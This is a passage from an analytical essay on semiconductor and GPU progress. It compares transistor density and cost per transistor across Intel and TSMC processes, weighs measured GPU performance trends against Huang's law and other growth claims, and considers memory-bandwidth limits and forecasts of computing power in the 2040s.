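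A formula promoted by Mark Bohr of Intel allows a fairer comparison. It takes a weighted average of two common cells, 60% for a logic gate with 4 transistors and 40% for a storage circuit with 32. On N5 these cells are 3 and 19 gate pitches wide, so

density = (0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 32/19) / (51 nm × 210 nm) ≈ 138 million transistors per square millimetre.

The formula covers only logic (the circuits that calculate), not on-chip memory. Chipmakers also quote it for their most compact cells. Angstronomics puts the density of N5's faster, larger cells at about 92 million transistors per square millimetre, close to the average for Nvidia's H100, a 2022 GPU.

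### Logic density

| Process | Production began | Million transistors per mm² | Gain over the previous process listed | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 22 nm | 2012 | 15.3 | – | – |
| Intel 14 nm | 2014 | 37.5 | 2.5-fold | 2 |
| Intel 10 nm | late 2018 at the earliest | 100.8 | 2.7-fold | 4 or more |
| Intel 18A | 2025 | 164–184 | 1.6- to 1.8-fold | up to 7 |
| TSMC N10 | 2017 | 52.5 | – | – |
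| TSMC N7 | 2018 | 90.6 | 1.7-fold | 1 |
| TSMC N5 | 2020 | 138 | 1.5-fold | 2 |
| TSMC N3E | 2023 | 215 | 1.6-fold | 3 |
| TSMC N2 | 2025 | 236 | 1.1-fold | 2 |

Intel's densities up to its 10-nanometre process come from *10 nm technology leadership*, a presentation by Intel vice president Mistry (2017). Angstronomics calculated the densities for TSMC's N7, N5 and N3E, the main version of its 3-nanometre process. The figures for 18A and N2 are the least certain, because they rest on estimates that anonymous SemiWiki forum posters made from public dimensions. The step from Intel's 10-nanometre process to 18A skips some processes in between.

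Intel's density rose from 3.3 million transistors per square millimeter in 2007 to 37.5 million in 2014, doubling every two years as Moore had predicted in 1975. From 2014 to 2025 it doubled about every five years. TSMC's slowdown came later. Its density doubled in a little over two years between 2017 and 2020, then grew from 2020 to 2025 at a rate that would double it in six or seven years.

Intel had planned to keep to the schedule by taking larger steps less often, an approach it called "hyper scaling". A 2.7-fold gain in transistor density in the three years from 2014 to 2017 would have matched a doubling every two years. But in 2017, TOP500's *Intel Holds Pep Rally for Moore's Law* reported that 10-nanometre chips would arrive late that year at the earliest, and by April 2018 Flamm put their arrival in late 2018.

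Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used TSMC's record to argue that hardware will improve too slowly for AI to do most human work cheaply by 2043. They gave gains of 82%, 74% and 88% for the 10, 7 and 5 nm steps, but forecast only 30% for N3E and just over 10% for N2.

But the 88% assumes that N5 could reach 171 million transistors per square millimetre, a figure analysts got by multiplying N7's density by TSMC's claimed 1.8-fold gain. TSMC based that claim on a sample processor core, whose area depends on the speed it is designed for. Apple's first N5 chip had 11.8 billion transistors on about 88 square millimetres, or 134 million per square millimetre. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concluded that Apple had reached only 78% of the maximum possible density. The measurements suggest a simpler explanation, that the maximum was 138 million and Apple came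 close to it.

With the measured figure, the gain at N5 falls to 52% and the gain at N3E rises to 56%, near the 60% that TSMC states. The 30% forecast is much too low for logic but roughly right for a whole chip, since the other parts hardly shrank. If half of a chip is logic, as in the mix TSMC uses as a guide, a 1.6-fold gain in logic density alone raises the whole chip's density by about 23%.

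The forecast for N2 was about right. TSMC reports a gain in chip density of more than 15% over its 3-nanometre process, and the formula gives about 10% for logic. N2 is now in products. Bhirani's *Apple's Ultimate Chip! What's inside A20 PRO* reports that Apple introduced the A20 Pro, a phone chip made on a 2-nanometre process, in September 2026.

Intel and Samsung began producing their counterparts to N2 in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung* dates the start of production to about the middle of the year for Samsung's SF2, November for Intel's 18A and December for N2. It describes SF2 as arguably an older Samsung process under a new name. TechInsights, a research firm cited in Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared*, estimates 313 million transistors per square millimetre for N2, 238 million for 18A and 231 million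 for SF2. These estimates aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because going from 215 million for N3E to 313 million for N2 would be a 46% increase, which TSMC has never claimed. Both sets of estimates put N2 well ahead of 18A in density.

TSMC's published plans point to further slow growth. TSMC promises more than 20% higher logic density from A14, due in 2028. Its successor A13, due in 2029, will reduce area by another 6%, according to TSMC (2026). If A14 raises density by only 20%, the two steps together will raise it by about 28% in about four years. At that pace, density would take more than a decade to double.

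Angstronomics explains why cells are hard to shrink further. The gate pitch must fit the gate, an electrical contact and the insulation between them, and none of these can become much thinner. Cell height depends largely on the wires above the transistors, and thinner wires have more resistance, a problem Dennard and colleagues described in 1974. Engineers therefore increasingly save space by rearranging the cell. In Intel's 10-nanometre process, a shorter cell and a tighter gate pitch cut the area to about half. Putting the contact directly over the gate cut the remaining area by roughly 10%, and using one spacer gate between neighbouring cells instead of two cut it by about another 20%, leaving 37% of the original area. The second spacer gate can be removed only once, and Moore warned in 1975 that such gains, which he called "cleverness", run out.

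### Memory cells

Much of a modern chip is SRAM, the memory used for caches. Its cells had long shrunk along with everything else, and Intel's 10-nanometre process still cut their area by about 40%. Progress then nearly stopped. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Kicks Off 3nm Production* gives the area of an SRAM cell as 0.021 square micrometres on TSMC's 5-nanometre process, N5, and 0.0199 on its first 3-nanometre process, a reduction of about 5%. James's *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* reports that cells on N3E, a later 3-nanometre process, are no smaller than those on N5.

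AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Process Technology* uses a rule of thumb that memory takes up 70% of a modern chip's area and logic 30%. Before the final cell sizes were known, it estimated that such a chip would shrink by about 26% at most in moving from N5 to 3 nanometres. If logic becomes 1.6 times denser and memory density doesn't change, the new area is 0.3/1.6 + 0.7, or 89% of the old one, so the chip shrinks by only 11%.

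### Cost per transistor

Flamm writes the cost of a transistor as a product:

cost per transistor = processing cost per unit area of good silicon × area per transistor.

For decades, the cost per unit area of silicon rose only slowly. Each new process cost more per wafer, but manufacturers occasionally moved to larger wafers, which brought the cost per unit area back down. The area of each transistor halved with every generation. With a new generation every three years, the cost of a transistor therefore fell by about 21% a year. When the industry sped up to one every two years in the mid-1990s, the rate rose to almost 30%.

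The cost of processing each square millimetre of wafer has since risen faster, and the area of each transistor has fallen more slowly. Flamm dates the end of the two-year cycle to 2014. The last change of wafer size, to a diameter of 300 millimetres, came around 2002. The industry expected 450-millimetre wafers at the 22-nanometre generation but never adopted them. Without larger wafers, a transistor gets cheaper only if density rises faster than the processing cost per square millimetre. At N2, a rise of much more than 15% in that cost would cancel the whole gain in chip density.

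In 2023 Milind Shah of Google told a course at IEDM, an annual transistor conference, that cost scaling had "stalled at 28 nm" and remained flat from one generation to the next. TSMC began mass production at 28 nanometres in about 2012. Or-Bach, who reported Shah's remark, had made the same claim in 2014 and runs a company that promotes an alternative, stacking circuits in three dimensions. Shah has no such stake, and other chip buyers have made similar complaints. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quote the technology chief of AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, who said in 2022 that transistors would keep improving but were becoming more expensive.

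More recent estimates are worse. In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, the analyst Bajarin (2026) modelled the cost of making a billion transistors on a large AI chip as about $5.4 on N5 and about $11 on A16, a TSMC process planned to follow N2. He is more confident that the cost is rising than he is in the exact figures, since he had to piece together much of the data. He estimates that the cost was flat or falling slightly until N3E and started to rise at N2. Equipment costs support this independently of the rest of his model. Equipment to process 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion for N5 and costs $28 to $30 billion for N2 and A16, a rise of 75% to 88%, while logic density rose about 70% from N5 to N2. So the equipment cost per transistor has not fallen. Chip makers' research spending, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe as the highest ever, is an additional cost.

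Intel disagreed in 2017. Mistry said that hyper scaling kept the cost per transistor falling at its traditional rate, because denser cells made up for more expensive printing. His colleague Stacy Smith said that it was falling slightly faster than before, according to HotHardware's *Intel Details Cannonlake's Advanced 10nm FinFET Node*. EEJournal (2017) noted that Intel's charts had no numbers on the vertical axis. The points for 10 and 7 nanometres were forecasts, made before the delays to the 10-nanometre process became clear. Intel's claim may still have been true of its own factories up to 14 nanometres. It had reported its wafer costs as an index, and Flamm calculates from that index that the area per transistor shrank by 38% per generation from 130 to 22 nanometres. At that rate, the cost per transistor falls as long as the cost per unit area rises by less than 61% per generation.

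Outsiders rarely see manufacturing costs and have to work from prices, which also depend on competition and demand. Suppose a chip costs $100 to make. At a gross margin of 75%, about what Bajarin reports for GPUs, it sells for $400. If competition cuts the margin to 50%, the price halves to $200 without any technical progress. A shortage raises the price. The price of an old chip can also fall because its maker has to keep it attractive beside a new one. Flamm found that price declines had slowed for memory chips, chips from foundries and Intel's processors. The evidence against a slowdown came mainly from Intel's processors, and he argues that there are economic reasons for their prices to behave differently from those of other chips.

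### What extends the trend

**Extreme-ultraviolet lithography (EUV)** uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 in the previous machines, so it can print finer lines. Without EUV, a factory has to build one dense layer from several coarser patterns, which adds steps and cost. Intel's 10-nanometre process, for example, used a method that turns each printed line into four. By the 3-nanometre generation, some layers needed several patterns even with EUV. James notes that TSMC went back to single patterns on some layers of N3E to save money, giving up some density. A newer type of machine, High-NA EUV, collects light over a wider angle and so prints finer detail. TSMC plans to do without it through 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). The technology chief of ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, said in 2022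 that he suspected High-NA would be the last increase in that angle.

**Gate-all-around transistors** reduce leakage. In the fin-shaped transistors that Intel adopted at 22 nanometres, the gate covers three sides of a raised strip of silicon. In gate-all-around transistors, current flows through a stack of thin sheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet. This gives the gate better control of the current and lets the transistor run at a slightly lower voltage. The main benefit is lower energy use. TSMC says N2, its first process of this kind, runs 15% faster at the same power, or uses 30% less power at the same speed, than its 3-nanometre process.

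**Backside power delivery** moves a chip's power wires to its underside. These wires have to be thick, and on the front they compete for space with the signal wires. Intel's 18A already uses backside power. TSMC's A16, which has slipped to 2027, will use a more complex version that connects power directly to each transistor's source and drain, according to 3DTested's *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year*. Intel has not gained a density lead from the method, and TrendForce reports that it prioritized performance per watt.

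**Advanced packaging** joins several pieces of silicon, or dies, into one product. Lithography machines cannot print a die larger than about 800 square millimetres. *How We'll Reach a 1 Trillion Transistor GPU*, by Liu and Wong, two senior figures at TSMC, reports that the largest GPUs already reach this limit. Manufacturers get around it by mounting several dies, along with stacks of memory, on a larger piece of silicon that contains the wiring between them. They can also stack dies and make each on the process that suits it. AMD's MI300A has nine 5-nanometre compute dies on top of four 6-nanometre dies that hold the cache, which gains little from a newer process. TSMC now sells packages with 5.5 times the area of the largest single die. For 2028 it plans one with 14 times that area, enough for about ten large compute dies.

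Liu and Wong expect GPUs to grow from about 100 billion transistors to a trillion within a decade, a doubling every three years. Most of that growth will have to come from more silicon, since TSMC's density is rising far more slowly. Combining several dies in one package raises cost and power along with the transistor count, as a larger chip would, so it does not improve performance per dollar or energy efficiency. It can still make a program run faster, because data moves more quickly between dies in one package than between separate chips.

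### The dispute of 2022

In 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Moore's law had largely run its course, while Intel maintained that it was alive and well. Huang was talking about computing performance. He described the old law as a tenfold gain every five years, or a doubling every 18 months, and the new one as a twofold gain in the same period. Over ten years, he said, the gain would be four times instead of 100 times. The tenfold version is the popular form of the law, and it depended on Dennard scaling, whose end Huang gave as part of the explanation. Nvidia had a commercial interest in his claim, since it promotes its GPUs by arguing that ordinary processors no longer improve fast enough.

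Intel was judging Moore's Law by transistor counts. Its 2017 presentations had defended the law on density and cost per transistor, and the research that Intel (2023) said would "extend Moore's Law" was on stacking transistors on top of one another. Counts per chip and per package are still rising, but Intel's own record since 2014 favours Huang on whether density still doubles every two years.

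## 2012 to 2023: where the gains in GPU performance came from

The peak speed of GPUs rose much faster than transistor density after 2012. Logic density rose ninefold from Intel's 22-nanometre process of 2012 to TSMC's 5-nanometre process of 2020. By Nvidia's count, the speed of its best GPU for running AI models rose a thousand-fold between 2012 and 2022. A second decade at that rate would bring a million-fold gain in twenty years. Whether this is possible depends on where the first thousand-fold gain came from, because designers can use some of its sources only once.

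### Why a GPU suits matrix multiplication

Training or running a neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. To multiply two matrices with n rows and n columns each, a computer calculates each of the n² entries of the result by multiplying n pairs of numbers and adding up the products. This takes n³ multiplications and about as many additions.

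No entry in the product of two n-by-n matrices depends on any other, so a chip can work on all of them at once. In terms of Amdahl's law, nearly all of the work can be divided. Every entry takes the same sequence of steps, so one instruction can direct many arithmetic units. The calculation uses each input number n times, so the chip can keep a number close by after fetching it from memory and reuse it.

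A CPU gains little from this regularity, because handling each instruction takes far more energy than the arithmetic. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gave an extreme example in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). On a CPU that reorders instructions to run them faster, adding two 16-bit integers takes 250 picojoules, of which the addition itself uses 0.032 picojoules.

A GPU spreads this overhead over many operations. Nvidia's GPUs consist of many small processors, each issuing one instruction to a whole group of simple cores (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026). The H100 has 16,896 active FP32 cores. Each does one multiplication and one addition per tick, so at about 2 GHz the chip has a peak speed of 67 trillion FLOP/s.

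In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, which are circuits built only to multiply small matrices. A first-generation tensor core multiplied two 4-by-4 matrices of FP16 numbers and added a third in each clock cycle, a total of 64 multiplications and 64 additions. That year, Nvidia's best data center GPU was 5.1 times as fast at FP16 as AMD's, which had no such circuits. AMD introduced its own version in 2020, and by 2025 its best GPU was 12% faster than Nvidia's at FP16.

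### Measured growth rates

In 2022 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, merged two older datasets into a list of 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia had released between 2006 and 2021. It divided each GPU's peak FP32 speed by its price, fitted an exponential trend, and found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. The doubling time was 2.95 years for the models with the best performance per dollar in each month, and 2.07 years for 26 models that researchers had used for well-known machine learning systems.

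The rate for machine learning GPUs is the fastest of the three but also the least certain. The 95% confidence interval for its doubling time is 1.54 to 3.13 years, which would give a gain of between 80-fold and 8,000-fold over two decades. Epoch AI suspected that the faster rate partly reflected AI researchers moving to better GPUs over the years, and it considered a doubling time of 2.5 years more reliable.

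Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers 47 chips from 2010 to 2023 used in notable machine learning experiments. Their peak FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years and their speed per watt every 3 years. Transistors per chip doubled every 2.9 years, while clock speeds showed no significant trend. FP32 speed therefore grew only a little faster than the transistor count.

Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT found much faster growth when they fitted the same kind of trend to the specifications of 102 Nvidia data center GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. Peak speed doubled every 1.43 years at FP16 and every 1.67 years at FP32. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from the memory beside it, doubled every 3.41 years.

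| Source | Quantity | Doubling time (years) | Growth over twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | FP32 speed per dollar, all 470 GPUs | 2.46 | 280-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | the same, best models of each month | 2.95 | 110-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | the same, GPUs used in machine learning | 2.07 | 810-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | FP32 speed | 2.3 | 410-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | FP32 speed per watt | 3.0 | 100-fold |
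| Del Sozzo and colleagues | FP16 speed | 1.43 | 16,000-fold |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | FP32 speed | 1.67 | 4,000-fold |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | FP16 speed per dollar | 2.0 | 940-fold |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | FP32 speed per dollar | 2.5 | 230-fold |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | memory bandwidth | 3.41 | 58-fold |

Even the fastest of these rates falls short of a million-fold gain by a factor of about 60, and performance per dollar falls short by a factor of at least a thousand.

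The two groups' results differ partly because they chose different chips. Epoch AI's 2022 list includes many graphics cards for games, and its 2023 list includes chips from several manufacturers. Del Sozzo and colleagues included only the product line that does most AI work, and argue that Epoch AI gives too much weight to chips that few people use for AI.

How each source treats tensor cores matters more. Epoch AI tracks them separately from ordinary cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues put both in a single series and switch to the tensor cores' speed as soon as a GPU has them, because the two kinds of core compete for the same space on the chip. From 2020 on, their "FP32" series therefore uses speeds for TF32, a format with only 19 bits that the H100 processes about seven times as fast as true FP32.

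That step may explain most of the disagreement. At 51% a year, their rate for FP32, performance would grow about 1,750-fold from 2007 to 2025. Without the sevenfold step, the growth is about 250-fold, or a doubling every 2.3 years, which is Epoch AI's rate. The calculation is rough because a fitted trend doesn't pass exactly through its first and last points. The FP16 series contains another such step. Nvidia's GPUs had no FP16 circuits before 2016, so the researchers used FP32 speeds for earlier chips, and the trend includes the gain from halving the number of bits.

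The gap nearly closes for performance per dollar because the launch prices of Nvidia's data center GPUs rose by about 15% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP32 speed per dollar rose 31% a year, compared with the 30% they cite from Epoch AI. They did not adjust for inflation, which would have made their figure somewhat higher. The figure is also less certain than their figures for speed because they could not find prices for roughly a third of the GPUs.

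Del Sozzo and colleagues' method is better for a history of the chips that AI developers bought, since developers did use tensor cores and FP16. Epoch AI's method is safer for forecasts, because extending the 1.43-year doubling for twenty years assumes that Nvidia will keep finding gains as large as those from tensor cores and from halving the number of bits.

### The 7,000-fold claim

A larger figure comes from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, an annual survey by the university's institute for human-centred AI. It reports that GPU performance has increased roughly 7,000 times since 2003, and performance per dollar 5,600 times.

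The peak FP32 speed of the median new GPU grew 7,000-fold between 2003 and 2022. It was 22.3 trillion FLOP/s in 2022, so it must have been about 3 billion in 2003. This comparison leaves out tensor cores and lower precision. The speed doubled every 1.5 years, a rate that would give about 11,000-fold growth in twenty years.

This is much faster than Epoch AI's trend for FP32 speed, even though Stanford HAI built on Epoch AI's work. The most likely reason is the starting point. Epoch AI dropped all GPUs from before 2006 because it could not check their speeds, and only one of the early models it lists has an official FLOP/s figure. Those early GPUs were also a different kind of product, since Nvidia did not release CUDA, the software that lets programmers use its GPUs for general calculations, until 2007.

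The 7,000-fold figure depends heavily on those early years. If FP32 speed had doubled every 2.31 years from 2006 to 2022, as in Epoch AI's data, it would have risen about 120-fold. Reaching 7,000-fold would also require an almost 60-fold rise between 2003 and 2006, or a doubling every six months. That is hard to believe as a measure of progress in the same kind of chip.

The end point looks unusual too. Median speed nearly tripled between 2021 and 2022, while median performance per dollar rose only 1.4-fold, so the 2022 sample probably contained more expensive models. The 7,000-fold figure is therefore weak evidence that GPUs double in speed every 1.5 years, and it doesn't measure the speed of the best GPU or the total compute of all GPUs.

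### Huang's law

In a 2018 keynote, Jensen Huang said there was "a new law going on". According to The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on*, he said that GPUs had sped up simulations of molecules 25-fold in five years, compared with tenfold under Moore's law. Journalists named the claim Huang's law. At that rate, the gain over twenty years would be 390,000-fold. Nvidia now promotes a different version, which Merritt sets out in *Heeding Huang's Law* on the company's blog. It claims a thousand-fold gain in ten years in the speed of a single GPU at inference, which means running a trained model.

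Dally gave the data behind it. The K20X of 2012 did 3.94 trillion operations per second, and the H100 does 4,000 trillion. But the operations are of different kinds. The K20X's are FP32 operations. The H100's are 8-bit operations, and the count includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The gain between the same two chips depends heavily on what one counts:

| H100 operations counted | Trillion per second | Gain over the K20X at FP32 | Gain if repeated for a second decade |
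|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, ordinary cores | 67 | 17-fold | 290-fold |
| TF32, tensor cores | 495 | 130-fold | 16,000-fold |
| FP16, tensor cores | 990 | 250-fold | 63,000-fold |
| 8-bit, tensor cores | 1,980 | 500-fold | 250,000-fold |
| 8-bit, including skipped zeros | 4,000 | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

The 17-fold gain at FP32 is a doubling every 2.4 years, in line with Epoch AI's trend for all GPUs. Most of the thousand-fold gain comes from changes in the operations themselves. These changes benefited users because AI models tolerate them. FP16 is the better guide to training, which Epoch AI says often uses higher precision than inference to keep models accurate.

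Dally split the thousand-fold gain into factors of about 16 from lower precision, 12.5 from specialised instructions, 2.5 from new manufacturing processes and 2 from skipping zeros. The Next Platform, a trade publication, reported the same total as 4 from precision, 100 from architecture and 2.5 from processes and clock speed. In both versions, new processes account for a factor of about 2.5 and everything else for about 400. Precision's share of the 400 depends on whether one counts only the shorter numbers or also the simpler circuits they allow.

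The 16-fold gain from precision comes from the way multipliers work. Long multiplication of two b-digit numbers requires b² small products, so a multiplier with a quarter as many bits needs about a sixteenth of the circuitry. Energy use falls by a similar factor. In figures Dally quotes for a 45-nanometre process, multiplying two 32-bit integers took 3.1 picojoules and multiplying two 8-bit integers took 0.2, about 16 times less. Lower precision saves less on addition, which needs circuitry and energy roughly in proportion to the number of bits.

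Designers can repeat this gain only in part. Going from 8 bits to 4 would shrink the multiplier fourfold. A second 16-fold gain would require 2-bit numbers, which can take only four values, and one bit is the minimum. Accuracy suffers well before that limit. Rounding to a 4-bit integer can change a value by up to 33%. Dally proposed spacing the sixteen available values logarithmically, which cuts the maximum error to 9%. Nvidia has already taken part of the remaining gain by supporting FP4, a 4-bit format, in its GPUs since 2024. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that the number of bits can keep falling.

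Specialised instructions reduce the overhead per operation. Dally put the energy a GPU uses to fetch and decode an instruction and collect its data at 30 picojoules. An instruction for a single FP16 multiply-and-add uses another 1.5 on the arithmetic, for a total of 31.5. An instruction that multiplies two small FP16 matrices uses 110 on the arithmetic and the same 30 on overhead. If it covers 64 multiply-and-adds, as on the first tensor cores, each uses about 2.2 picojoules, roughly a fourteenth of the energy of the single-operation instruction.

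Little of that overhead is left to save. In the latest instruction on Dally's list, which multiplies matrices of 8-bit integers, the arithmetic takes 160 picojoules and the overhead takes 30, so removing all the overhead would cut the energy by a factor of only 1.2. Nvidia also made room for tensor cores by giving up other functions, and designers can reuse that space only once. Since the H100, Nvidia's best GPUs have become slower at FP64 arithmetic, which scientific simulations need, and AMD's best GPU of 2025 is 63 times as fast at it as Nvidia's.

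New manufacturing processes contributed little to the thousand-fold gain. Dally puts their share at 2.5-fold, over the three steps from 28 nanometres to 16, 7 and 5. That is close to what physics would suggest, because at a fixed voltage each generation cuts the energy needed to switch a transistor about 1.4-fold, and three generations cut it 2.7-fold. Manufacturers can repeat this kind of gain, but density has improved more slowly since 2020, so another 2.5-fold in ten years is an optimistic assumption.

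The last factor comes from sparsity, the presence of many zeros in a model's tables. After training a model, developers can often set its least important numbers to zero with little loss of accuracy. Since 2020, Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to skip zeros if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. This doubles the peak speed but does nothing for a model without that pattern, so Del Sozzo and colleagues leave it out of their main figures. "We're not done with sparsity," Dally said, according to NVIDIA's *Wide Horizons*. With three zeros in every four numbers, a chip could double its peak speed again, if models still worked well.

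By these estimates, if designers move all the work from 8 bits to 4, remove the remaining overhead, get another 2.5-fold gain from processes and double the use of zeros, the gain over a second decade would be roughly 4 × 1.2 × 2.5 × 2 = 24-fold, or a doubling every 2.2 years. If the work could move to 2 bits, the gain would be about 100-fold. Neither figure allows for larger chips, higher power or future inventions. Someone who made the same list in 2012 might well have missed tensor cores.

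Dally also presented a test chip that suggests some room for improvement. Made on a 5-nanometre process, it did 95.6 trillion operations per joule, about ten times as many as the H100. But it did so with 4-bit numbers, with inputs that were half zeros, and at 0.46 volts, which saves energy but is far below the voltage at which the chip runs fastest. Much of the tenfold gain therefore comes from factors already in the calculation above.

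Huang's more recent claims rely on these factors even more. In 2024 he presented a thousand-fold gain in eight years, from the P100's 19 trillion FP16 operations per second in 2016 to the B200's 20,000 trillion FP4 operations per second. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so at FP16 and without skipped zeros the gain would be about 130-fold. The B200 also has two large dies instead of one. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the claim rests on only five GPUs and mixes precisions, which produces a growth rate of 138% a year, more than twice what they found for FP16.

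### From the A100 to the H100

The step between two successive chips shows the sources of growth without a change of precision. Nvidia released the A100 in 2020 and the H100 in 2022. Slides from an earlier talk by Dally, which the ACM, a professional society for computing, hosts, give the A100 a peak of 312 trillion FP16 operations per second without skipped zeros. The H100 reaches about 990 trillion, which is 3.2 times as many. Three changes account for this:

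- **Density.** The H100 has about 80 billion transistors on a die of nearly the same size, which makes it about 50% denser. This matches the measured gain in logic density from TSMC's 7-nanometre process to its 5-nanometre process.
- **Clock speed.** The maximum rose about 40%, from 1.4 GHz to 2.0.
- **Operations per transistor per tick.** These rose about 50%, largely because each new generation of tensor core multiplies larger tables at every tick.

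Together, these give 1.5 × 1.4 × 1.5 = 3.15. The split between the last two factors is approximate because the H100's tensor cores have their own maximum clock speed. If they run slower than the rest of the chip, more of the gain comes from design.

A large part of this gain came from using more power. The A100's thermal design power, the heat its cooling must be able to remove, is 400 watts, and the H100's is 700. Speed rose 3.2-fold and power 1.75-fold, so operations per joule rose only 1.8-fold in two years, a rate of doubling every 2.3 years. Because voltage hardly falls any more, a faster clock increases heat at least in proportion, so designers can't count on raising clock speed by 40% in every generation. The density gain is also harder to repeat, because density has grown more slowly since the 5-nanometre generation.

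Benchmarks show a smaller gain than the specifications. MLPerf is an industry contest that measures how long systems take to train a fixed set of models. According to Dally's slides, the H100 ran up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had in its first results two and a half years earlier. Over that period, better software alone had made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast. If both maxima come from the same model, the H100 was about 2.7 times as fast as the A100 with the improved software, compared with 3.2 times in the specifications.

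### Memory bandwidth and real speed

A chip reaches its peak speed only if its arithmetic units never wait for data. A GPU's working memory sits on separate chips beside the processor, and the connection between them limits how fast data can arrive. On the H100, this connection carries about 3.4 trillion bytes per second. An FP16 number takes two bytes, so the memory can supply about 1.7 trillion numbers per second, while the tensor cores can do 990 trillion operations per second. To keep the cores busy, the chip has to use each number it loads in about 580 operations.

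Matrix multiplication can achieve this if the tables are large. Multiplying two n-by-n tables takes about 2n³ operations and moves 3n² numbers, because two tables go in and one comes out. That makes 2n/3 operations per number, so n must be about 870. Three tables of that size take about 4.5 megabytes, which fits in the H100's on-chip memory. The chip can work through larger tables in blocks.

Other work reuses its data far less. A chatbot that writes one word at a time for a single user multiplies each of the model's tables by one column of numbers. Each entry is used in only one multiplication and one addition, so memory limits the chip to about 3.4 trillion operations per second, or 0.3% of its peak. Operators get much closer to the peak by serving many users at once, which lets the chip use each entry many times. Lower precision does not remove the problem, because with 8-bit numbers the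 memory supplies twice as many numbers per second but the peak speed also doubles.

Epoch AI reports that AI training typically reaches 20% to 70% of a chip's peak speed, and common programs on supercomputers reach 5% to 20%. Large models don't fit on one GPU, so many GPUs have to share the work and exchange results, which also slows them down. The H100's fastest links to other GPUs carry 900 billion bytes per second, about a quarter of what its own memory supplies. Heat also keeps real speeds below the peak. Nvidia calculates its peak figures at the maximum clock speed, but Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that a GPU can hold that speed only for a limited time before it overheats.

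The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, which engineers call the memory wall, has widened steadily. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, FP16 speed grew 62% a year and memory bandwidth 23%. Bandwidth would have grown even more slowly if Nvidia's data center GPUs had not begun to use high-bandwidth memory in 2016. This memory has a much wider connection to the processor, and the first of these GPUs to use it could read data more than twice as fast as the best of the previous generation.

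If both trends continued for another twenty years, peak FP16 speed would rise 16,000-fold and bandwidth 58-fold. To reach that speed, a chip would have to use each number in about 160,000 operations, about 280 times as many as the H100 does. By the formula above, the tables would have to be 280 times as wide, and the on-chip memory that holds them 280² times as large, or about 350 gigabytes. On-chip memory cells have hardly shrunk since the 5-nanometre generation, so designers cannot expect to fit nearly that much on a chip. Unless bandwidth grows faster than it has, most programs could not use the extra peak speed.

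## Since 2020: forecasts of computing power in the 2040s

Recent forecasts for the early 2040s range from about a hundred times today's computing power to a million times or more. Much of the spread arises because some forecasters extrapolate the performance per dollar of single chips, while others count whole data centers running improved software.

### A century of performance per dollar

The best-known case for the higher figures is a chart by Ray Kurzweil. It shows how many calculations per second a fixed sum of money bought on the best machine of each period since the 1890s. The machines include one used in the 1890 US census and one that helped break the German Enigma cipher. A 2021 update ends with the D1, an AI chip that Tesla designed for its own supercomputer. The updated chart shows a roughly 10^19-fold gain over some 120 years, which is 63 doublings, or one every 1.9 years.

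The line also bends upward. People who rely on the chart put the doubling time at two years for the whole period and one year for the most recent 35 years, and some plan on the trend lasting another twenty years. Doubling every year for that long would bring a million-fold gain.

They attribute the line's steadiness to new technologies replacing old ones. Any single technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits. Before it stalls, another takes over. Vacuum tubes replaced electromechanical relays, transistors replaced tubes, and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. On this view, the end of Dennard scaling matters little because GPUs took over from CPUs, and chips designed only for AI are now taking over from GPUs.

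Careful measurements show slower growth than the yearly doubling. At the 2.46-year doubling time that Epoch AI found, performance per dollar rose about 70-fold between 2006 and 2021, while a yearly doubling would have raised it 33,000-fold. The chart can rise faster because each point is a hand-picked machine, and because recent chips do less precise arithmetic than older ones. Some recent points also rely on guesses. Google, for example, does not publish a price for its AI chips, TPUs (tensor processing units).

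The latest replacements also differ from the earlier ones because they keep the same switch. Relays, tubes and transistors are different switches, and each new one was faster or used less energy. CPUs, GPUs and AI chips all use the CMOS transistor, so moving work from one to the next saves overhead around the arithmetic, and designers can remove that overhead only once. The chart is good evidence that engineers have replaced their switches several times, but it doesn't show whether the next switch will be ready when silicon transistors stop improving.

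### The million-fold claims of Huang and Dean

Jensen Huang of Nvidia has several times claimed a million-fold gain over ten years rather than twenty, which requires roughly a fourfold increase every year. In a March 2022 keynote, covered in BigDATAwire's *Nvidia CEO Touts a ‘Million X’ Speedup in AI* (2022), he credited the past decade's gain to accelerated computing "at data center scale and combined with machine learning".

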